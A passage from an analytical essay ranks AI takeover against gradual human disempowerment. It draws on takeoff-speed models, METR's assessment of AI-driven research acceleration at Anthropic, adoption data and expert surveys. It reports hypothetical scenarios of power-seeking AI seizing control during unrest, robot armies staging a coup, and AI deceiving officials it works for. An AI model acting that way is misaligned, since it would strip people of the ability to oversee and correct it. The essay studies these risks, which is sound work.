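Arnold thinks the superintelligent systems would probably see the problem coming and agree to prevent it, and that this would count as a solution. But systems that still care about human values would have to act while they were dominant, and even a year's delay could amount to centuries of evolution for minds that run so quickly. They would also have to maintain a safeguard that could permanently stop every grabby lineage without preventing all the good kinds of change. Arnold reports Hanson's objection that this would require an absurd amount of power and could lead to stagnation.

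A commenter made a different objection, asking what someone in 1712 could have done to make the steam engine go well. That person might have foreseen trains but not most of what followed. The commenter also had not seen a convincing plan that relied on an all-powerful safeguard, and feared that planning so far ahead would make things harder.

Arnold's scenario is hard to place in the ranking. It starts like gradual disempowerment, with no coordinated seizure of power and many AI systems competing in an economy that people no longer run. It ends with AI systems taking what humans have left, which looks more like takeover. It supports the view that a slow takeoff doesn't make people safe, but not that gradual disempowerment is the larger risk. It also depends on alignment remaining incomplete for years, an assumption Davidson disputes.

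### People who fight back

Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include almost no human reactions that would slow the process, such as strikes, new political parties or sabotage. The scenarios contain many feedback loops, but in his reading these only make things worse.

Workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks that resistance to AI could be better organised than in the past because many of the people losing their jobs would be highly skilled. He imagines a split between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or investments depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of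 it.

The conflict might begin before AI becomes especially capable. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, a sharp break in society caused by people acting on their expectation of superintelligence. It could lead governments to restrict AI so severely that superintelligence never arrives. A revolt could also fail, and its suppression might strengthen the existing order for decades. He expects different results in the United States, China and the European Union because their governments and labour laws differ so much.

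Jedlička's history is less encouraging for the disempowered than it may seem, since he admits that the direct effects of the Luddite and Swing revolts were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also answer that a state with automated police has little to fear from an uprising, though Jedlička complains that they treat this possibility only in passing. Resistance has the best chance while the government still needs workers and human police, and a slow takeoff prolongs that period.

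Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time and then break off in sudden unrest that nobody had predicted, and that an AI takeover attempt might also occur. In Christiano's story, influence-seeking systems would try to take over during a period of conflict. Unrest might lead a frightened government to hand more of its security to AI, or it might disable the human institutions that could have stopped a takeover. Resistance could therefore make gradual disempowerment less likely to finish while making takeover more likely.

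### What slowness changes for each risk

In the small model's slow case, with a at 0.5 and g at 0.3, takeover becomes the larger risk if growing dependence on AI raises the yearly takeover rate by one percentage point each year, from 5% to 15%. The chance of takeover within the decade is then 63%, up from 39%.

| Ten-year slow takeoff | Gradual disempowerment first | Takeover first |
|---|---|---|
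| Constant takeover rate | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Takeover rate rises with dependence | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Rate rises, but alignment research raises a to 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| The same, and resistance lowers g to 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The inputs are invented, but they show that the ranking of the two dangers depends on what people do during a ten-year takeoff as well as on its length. If researchers use the time to make power-seeking AI unlikely, gradual disempowerment can be the larger risk. If organisations mostly use it to hand control to AI, takeover becomes easier. If citizens use it to organise, gradual disempowerment may never be completed.

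A slow takeoff raises the risk of gradual disempowerment relative to takeover most if AI can replace most workers and officials many years before it could win a conflict with humans. The takeover rate would then stay near zero for the whole decade. Gradual disempowerment would be complete before any takeover in 30% of futures, and takeover would come first in almost none, although the state would already be automated if a power-seeking system came along later. This scenario requires a long gap between the two levels of capability. If the skills an AI needs to run a ministry also let it deceive the officials there, the gap may be short, even if AI takes decades to acquire those skills.

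## How fast AI capability and AI adoption are moving

Researchers can't yet observe how much time would pass between AI being able to run a ministry and AI being able to overpower one, but they can measure how quickly AI systems improve and how quickly firms adopt them. A widening gap between capability and adoption strengthens the argument for ranking takeover first, and a narrowing gap weakens it. Most figures on capability come from the companies that build AI, while most figures on adoption come from government statisticians, academics and consultants.

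### When AI research feeds on itself

AI already helps with AI research, but an intelligence explosion requires that help to compound. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes how it might not. A first generation of digital researchers might double the performance of the next, which might then manage only a 1.5-fold improvement, and so on, so progress would jump and then immediately start to slow. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

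Researchers write r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling efficiency then lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If r is exactly 1, the next doubling needs twice as much work and has twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes as long as the last one. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months.

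| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |

Modest differences in r therefore separate a slow takeoff from a fast one, and the data can't yet pin r down well enough to tell which to expect. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that past efficiency gains in several kinds of software generally imply an r above 1, and they estimate a roughly even chance of an accelerating loop. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and got ranges that fall on both sides of 1 (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025). They warn that the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect.

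In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Forethought researchers Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that such an explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. These figures cover only software improvements, so more chips would add to the progress. Three years of progress in one would make a fast takeoff more likely, but would not by itself put takeover within months of the first AI that can replace people.

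These estimates assume that AI can do a researcher's whole job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing power from the share of research tasks it can do. Improving efficiency alone eventually runs into what economists call Baumol effects, where the steps that people still do limit the overall speed.

### Two yardsticks

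The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch reports that the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Released models have therefore improved quickly but steadily, with little sign so far of a runaway feedback loop.

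METR's time horizons, the lengths of task at which AI systems succeed half the time, used to show accelerating growth. The horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because its test suite has too few tasks that long. A system that succeeds at nearly everything in the suite could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, so the best-known evidence that progress was speeding up can no longer show whether it still is.

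In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam doubts that the horizons described ordinary work even before that. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that show AI completing much shorter tasks in practice. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time in real work grew far more slowly than METR's trend implied.

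Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so he has the least evidence about the company where the signs of acceleration are strongest. The figures might also understate progress if researchers gave AI harder work as it improved. But if he is broadly right, part of the apparent gap between capability and adoption comes from overrating capability, and firms may be slow to hand work to AI partly because it can't yet do the work.

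### What is happening inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings made by its own models. It reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main result was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

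The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes Anthropic's unreleased models. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. This may explain how Epoch's index could look steady while Anthropic sped up.

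According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

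METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun adding computing power faster. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this figure very uncertain. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these informal polls very little weight because people answered them quickly and a faster engineer doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

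Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mother Jones reported that critics also question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's estimate is more independent than Anthropic's own, but it still relies on material that Anthropic supplied.

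An earlier METR test on a public project had less dramatic results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models a version that people had already heavily optimised, with a budget of up to $10,000, and that the models made only small contributions. METR estimated, very roughly, that people need about $2,500 of work to speed up the training by one percent, so the full budget would have bought about a 4% improvement from human experts.

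The Anthropic findings support the second premise of the takeover-first argument, that AI able to seize control would arrive soon after AI able to replace people. They make a fast takeoff more plausible, and they show that a company's strongest models can do research for months before any outside firm or ministry can adopt them.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI could speed up research a great deal without setting off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when progress would keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. It calls this a self-sustaining acceleration, which depends on how much a better model helps in building the next one.

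They estimate the missing quantity by working backwards. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling effort doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. For the loop to sustain itself, research effort must therefore double with every 4.5 points of improvement, or grow by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

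The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain from a newer model. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

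The newer poll of Anthropic's staff doesn't clearly change this. If the company's index rises twice as fast as Epoch's usual 14 to 15 points a year, it gains nine or ten points in four months. A doubling of self-reported productivity in that time is a gain of about 8% per point, still below the threshold. However, the AI Futures forecasters think the gain per point has been rising, as do Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

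Some of the reported evidence points towards a stronger loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared Claude's research decisions with those of the company's human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. Both figures come from the companies, and a tiny share can still be small after growing 100-fold.

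Other evidence suggests that an acceleration might not last. AI may improve only some parts of training, producing a short "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power that training needs, and AI reduces what one of them uses by a factor of 100. The total falls by just under half, and further improvements to that process would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If chips for testing ideas are scarce, having more ideas won't help much. METR found no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months but had no confidence in that conclusion, and its analysis of them is redacted.

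A self-sustaining acceleration might not spread through the economy, either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, especially in fields such as software and mathematics where results are easy to check. The gap between what AI can do in a laboratory and what it does in offices would then widen. This would favour the takeover-first argument if the narrow skills included enough to seize power. Hacking is plausibly one of these skills, since it is easy to check whether a break-in worked. Keeping control of a country afterwards probably takes broader skills.

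### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times within a year. In December 2025 it released a model that put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved their median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues added coding speed-ups and revenue to their evidence, and the forecasts barely changed. In November the group concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

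METR's report was the main cause. Lifland and colleagues took its findings to mean that AI had progressed about 1.7 times as fast as normal, because a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal and 80% of that is about 0.7. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They then estimated the new date in several ways.

| What they extrapolated | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
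|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| How much faster staff feel they work | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's ratings of how much research Claude does | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of their data comes from one company and its staff. If Anthropic's index overstates progress, that error makes several of the dates too early. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned that the post might contain errors, and had not worked out why their earlier model went wrong. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are treating a possibility as the baseline.

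These forecasts are mainly about timelines, but they also imply a fast takeoff. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in the second half of 2027 and AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028, the two would be at most months apart. Organisations would have almost no time to adopt the first before the second arrived.

People inside the leading AI companies take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The magazine Exame reports that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The post *2027* on a personal blog, The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI has since rated a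 new Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement, but a blog is weak evidence for that, and the rating would be OpenAI's own. Company researchers see data that nobody else does, but their employers also benefit from being seen as close to a breakthrough.

### A century of progress in ten years

Very rapid change may not require an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even without a software feedback loop, AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade of matching human researchers.

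Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI research effort has been growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year running a model of a given quality gets about ten times cheaper and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models. In a cautious scenario where training runs stop growing, AI research effort would still grow fivefold a year, making it about ten million times larger after ten years.

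They then estimate that a hundred years of progress in ten would take a roughly 600-fold increase in total research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. To allow for slow physical experiments and limited equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a wide margin.

The weak point is the allowance for the physical world, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Drug trials, for example, may take years however many AI researchers design them. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could be fast enough to make up for slow fields. That may be true of technological progress overall, but a century of new mathematics would do much less to replace nurses and tax officials than a century of progress in robotics.

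The most useful point in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" for ranking the two dangers is that human institutions would not speed up to match technology. The paper describes the twentieth century's technology arriving ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. With that much change in a decade, gradual disempowerment could take ten years or less even without any AI improving itself explosively. This weakens the first premise, except in the shortest takeoffs.

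### Adoption

About 18% of US firms told the Census Bureau they used AI in November 2025, and about 22% did in July 2026, an increase of half a percentage point a month. If that continued, about 30% of firms would use AI at the end of 2027, by which time Lifland and colleagues think AI may be able to automate all white-collar work. Half of firms would use it in early 2031. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster, so these projections may be too low. But the survey also counts a shop that uses a chatbot to write adverts, so it is a poor measure of how many decisions people have handed over to AI.

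Large companies are further along. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Delegation can grow without visible profits, perhaps because useful AI takes time to raise them or because firms are handing work to systems that don't yet do it well.

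A survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found even less effect. Nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers. Executives may be poor forecasters of a technology that changes this quickly, but AI could replace most workers by 2028 only if nearly all of them are wrong about their own companies.

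Software is a good place to look for a gap between AI's capability and its effects because AI is unusually good at writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to use it. The finding supports the claim that capability runs ahead of its effects on the world. It also suggests that counting code may overstate progress inside AI companies, where merged code per engineer has risen roughly eightfold since 2024.

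Young workers may be the exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, at Stanford, found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find widespread displacement. The gap could have other causes, such as weak hiring in particular industries, but it fits a pattern in which firms stop recruiting beginners before they dismiss anyone. Because beginners become experienced staff, firms could lose the ability to go back to human work some years before the loss was visible in total employment.

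These figures suggest that the gap between AI capability and adoption is widening across the economy as a whole. Scores on Anthropic's index rose about twice as fast as before, while the share of US firms using AI rose by four percentage points in eight months and AI's measured effect on output remained small. That supports the premise that gradual disempowerment takes years. The comparison is rough, because the index measures how good the best systems are, while the Census counts how many firms use any AI system.

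Slow adoption may also limit the gap by slowing capability growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies need revenue to buy chips, and that even minor obstacles to deployment would slow revenue growth and further scaling. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects. For now, investors fund much of the companies' spending before the revenue arrives, so capability can keep growing faster than adoption as long as investors expect adoption to catch up.

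Inside AI companies, adoption follows capability much more closely. Anthropic's researchers use models that nobody outside the company has, and by the company's own ratings, the share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. National statistics average AI companies with restaurants and building firms, so they understate how much work people have handed over to AI where a fast takeoff would begin. They are a better guide to adoption in banks, ministries and police forces, which gradual disempowerment would also have to reach.

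## Which assumptions lead whom to which ranking

Among people who have written about both dangers, the ranking only partly follows the takeoff speed they expect. If speed decided the ranking, those who expect a fast takeoff would put takeover first, and those who expect a slow one would put gradual disempowerment first.

Comparing these people's views requires knowing when each expects very capable AI, how fast they expect takeoff to be, how likely they think alignment is to work, and which danger they rank first. Few have stated all four. They also rank the dangers by different criteria. Some rank them by likelihood, and others by how hard they would be to prevent or how much attention they deserve.

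### People who put takeover first

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the most certain of takeover. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. They think this outcome is easy to predict but its timing is hard to predict, so they don't give a date. Gradual disempowerment hardly figures in their forecast because it requires AI to keep obeying people, or at least tolerating them, for years after it could replace them.

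The AI Futures Project expects advanced AI to arrive early and takeoff to be fast, with a Superhuman AI Researcher probably arriving in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told The New York Times in 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has two endings. In one, misaligned systems kill almost everyone after people have let them advise the government and build a robot economy. In the other, developers get AI under control and a small committee of officials and executives ends up with enormous power. Neither ending is gradual disempowerment in the strict sense, though people in the first one give AI a great deal of control before the takeover.

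Kokotajlo is less sure of the dates than his headline forecasts suggest. In January 2026 he gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and another 10% that it would arrive after 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland's range ran from 2028 to 2165. Both forecasters therefore give real weight to futures in which organisations would have many decades to replace people.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave a 25% chance in 2025 that AI would automate AI research within four years and a 50% chance within eight. His median guess was that algorithms would then improve by a factor of 100,000 to a million in a single year, which would be a very fast takeoff. His estimate of takeover risk depends heavily on how much people do to reduce it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put it at 7% under Plan A, which assumes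 the most political will, and at 75% under Plan E, which assumes almost no dedicated effort. He also worries about humans using AI to seize power, but he doubts that humans as a whole would lose control if each AI system reliably served its user.

Christiano's latest estimate, from November 2026, is that if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, "we would be looking at something like a coin flip" (Christiano and Wiblin). He hopes the true figure is much lower because he doesn't expect companies to go quite that fast, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high with realistic policies. He thinks much of the risk is more than a year away, but sees meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months. He told the audience that, for most of them, an AI accident was the most likely cause of death. He gave no separate figure for gradual disempowerment, and his definition of takeover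 is broad enough to include some versions of it.

"Our top-rated problem is power-seeking AI takeover," Hadshar (2025) writes for 80,000 Hours in *Extreme power concentration*, which also counts a small group of humans gaining control among the most pressing problems. In its profile of gradual disempowerment, however, 80,000 Hours is "very uncertain" how likely the various scenarios are and finds them hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI. The profile lists several reasons someone might rank the problem lower, including that advanced AI might help people solve it and that disempowerment without scheming might fall short of an existential catastrophe. Because 80,000 Hours advises people on careers, it also considers whether a problem is solvable and neglected, so its ranking is only partly a judgement about likelihood.

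Davidson ranks misalignment and extreme concentration of power among humans above gradual disempowerment, each by the factor of ten already mentioned. He treats gradual disempowerment mainly as a useful way of thinking about those two risks. He spent a couple of days with the paper and called his notes very rough, so the factor of ten is a quick judgement by someone who knows the subject well.

### People who stress gradual disempowerment

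Jan Kulveit and David Krueger, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with others, have not given a probability for the scenario it describes. *Gradual Disempowerment* claims that even incremental progress in AI poses "a substantial risk of eventual human disempowerment". It also suggests that preventing this may be harder than preventing AI systems from pursuing openly harmful goals, but that does not settle which danger is more likely.

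Kulveit restated the case in October 2026 in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*. If people simply compete with the machines, he said, "we will probably lose." Jay Chooi, founder of Robocurve, which measures what AI-driven robots can do, put gradual disempowerment "on the very top of my list". He finds it about as worrying as engineered pandemics and more destructive cyberattacks. He thinks people talk a lot about rogue AI hacking into data centres but overlook that AI could take over the world by automating everything, as it is supposed to do. The experts in the report also warned that "gradual" does not mean far off.

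Duvenaud gave one of the highest estimates in August 2025, when he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he put "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. By "doom" he meant a world in which almost everything he values is gone, whether or not people are dead. Wiblin had asked him to divide the risk between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only a total. In the future he thinks most likely, humanity gets some way along gradual disempowerment, and then either alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens.

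This makes him hard to place in a two-way ranking. He expects gradual disempowerment early on, but he often expects something else to bring about the final outcome. Someone who ranks the two processes by which will complete first could count most of his forecast as takeover.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) ranks gradual disempowerment first if alignment works and a faster disaster first if it fails. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long even if alignment works.

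The clearest numerical ranking against takeover comes from a participant in the online discussion of the paper, who put gradual disempowerment at 40% and takeover at 10%. However, the 40% includes humans concentrating power.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rank neither danger first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because firms, regulators and professions are slow to adopt any technology. They expect human work to consist increasingly of controlling AI. They are more concerned about harms such as inequality, mass surveillance, concentration of power and democratic decline, which they think matter far more than AI catastrophes if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The slow growth in the number of US firms using AI fits their view better than the speed-up inside Anthropic does.

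### The positions side by side

A dash means that the statements above give no clear view.

| Who | Timelines | Takeoff | Odds that alignment works | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No date | Fast | Close to none with current methods | Takeover |
| Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | Fast | Kokotajlo: 70% chance of catastrophe (2024) | Takeover |
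| Greenblatt | Even odds of automated AI research by about 2033 | Fast | Takeover risk of 7% to 75%, depending on effort | Takeover |
| Christiano | Much faster progress within a year or two | Speeding up; he long expected a takeoff of a few years | Even odds of takeover if companies build AI as fast as possible | Takeover |
| 80,000 Hours | Possibly within a decade | Possibly an intelligence explosion | – | Takeover |
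| Davidson | – | About three years, possibly much faster | – | Misaligned AI or human power grabs |
| thezvi | Just under even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Probably fast | Low on a first attempt | Disempowerment if alignment works, otherwise a faster disaster |
| Duvenaud | – | Gradual at first, then perhaps sudden | Could fail partway through | Disempowerment begins, takeover may finish |
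| Discussion participant | – | – | 20% chance of scheming AI | Disempowerment or concentrated power, 40% to 10% |
| Kulveit and Krueger | – | Incremental progress is enough | Not enough to prevent disempowerment | Disempowerment, as the harder problem |
| Chooi | Soon | – | – | Disempowerment |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | Slow | Ordinary controls can manage the risk | Neither |

### How well takeoff speed predicts the ranking

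People who expect a fast takeoff tend to rank takeover first, as Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt do. thezvi thinks a faster disaster could happen first if alignment fails. No one in the table clearly expects a fast takeoff and also ranks gradual disempowerment first without conditions.

Takeoff speed predicts the ranking much less well at the slow end. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change and don't think humans will lose control. Kulveit and Krueger think incremental progress is dangerous enough, and they stress gradual disempowerment. Carlsmith worries about takeover, even though his argument doesn't need a sudden leap in AI capability.

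Christiano is the most useful case because his main fear stayed the same when his view of takeoff speed changed. He argued for a slow takeoff in 2018 and now expects much faster progress very soon, but he has worried about takeover throughout, and the scenario in his 2019 essay ended in takeover. If speed decided the ranking, he should have worried about gradual disempowerment first and moved to takeover as his view changed.

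One of Greenblatt's stories also shows why someone can expect a slower build-up and still rank takeover above gradual disempowerment. In the "sudden robot coup" he described to 80,000 Hours, the United States and China each build a vast robot army to compete with the other. Both governments are delighted with the build-up, and then the robots seize power. Greenblatt thinks this would not need very superhuman AI. The takeover might last days, but it relies on factories and armies that governments took years to build.

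Dalrymple and the experts who spoke to CBS News are exceptions in the other direction, because they treat the gradual loss of control as a near-term danger. People who expect rapid progress in AI can still stress disempowerment if they think organisations will also hand over decisions quickly.

Hadshar describes how a fast takeoff in the laboratory could lead to a slow loss of influence outside it. In her scenario, an American company automates AI research in 2029 and sets off an intelligence explosion, and its competitors follow within months. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. By 2035 the American economy has tripled. A few executives could seize power openly but don't need to, because they control the systems that draft the government's proposals, evaluate them and decide what officials get to see.

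Tripling in six years means growth of about 20% a year, slightly more than a four-year doubling requires. If the world economy grew at that rate, the takeoff might count as slow by Christiano's test even though it began with an intelligence explosion. A few humans still hold power at the end, so Hadshar classes the outcome as power concentration. To everyone else, it would look very much like gradual disempowerment.

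People who expect a fast takeoff are also among the most pessimistic about alignment, so either belief could explain why they put takeover first. To separate the effects of the two beliefs, we would need people who expect a fast takeoff but think alignment will probably work. The closest example here is Davidson's notes on what would happen if developers solved alignment, where he mostly worries about a few humans controlling everyone else. So if takeoff is fast and AI is aligned, the main danger might be neither AI takeover nor gradual disempowerment.

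### What surveys have found

A dozen prominent people are a poor sample, and many of them read and argue with each other. Surveys reach more people, but none has included a direct question on whether takeoff speed changes how respondents rank takeover against gradual disempowerment.

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They published the results in 2021, four years before Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment". They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of these causes was: a single hostile superintelligence of the kind Bostrom described, the bang from Christiano's essay, the whimper from the same essay, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, or anything else.

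The median answer for each of the five named causes was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "anything else" was 20%. Respondents disagreed so much that these similar medians mean little. For every cause, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Yet 64% of respondents put at least three of the causes at 10% or below. On a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (completely certain), the median respondent rated their confidence at 2.

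The survey's wording also mattered for which danger comes first. Respondents were to count a future as the whimper only if neither takeover scenario also happened. If people lost influence for 15 years and influence-seeking systems then seized control, that future would count as a takeover, however much influence people had already lost. Christiano expected roughly this sequence, so the survey would understate the whimper for anyone who agreed with him.

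Sixty-nine percent of respondents had become less worried about Bostrom's scenario since entering the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned against reading this as a loss of belief in fast takeoffs, since respondents might instead have come to think other disasters would happen first.

A survey from February 2026 covers 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question combined the two outcomes, so the results don't separate the risk of takeover from that of gradual disempowerment. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered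 preferences still had a major influence on it, even if nobody like today's humans existed.

The survey does show a difference by timelines. The median respondent gave even odds that AI able to automate over 90% of roles would exist by 2033. The organisers asked whether people trying to reduce existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems. Respondents who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards more for misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. That fits the idea that people with short timelines worry more about takeover, but timelines are different from takeoff speed. The question was also about where extra resources should go, so someone could answer "fewer" because they think takeover already gets plenty of attention.

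Differences in respondents' timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in their estimates of total risk (a correlation of −0.25). The respondents are not typical of AI researchers. One critic guessed that the people at the summit represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk. The critic added that widely read memos at the event had promoted concern about humans using AI to seize power, which is the problem 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

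### What else explains the rankings

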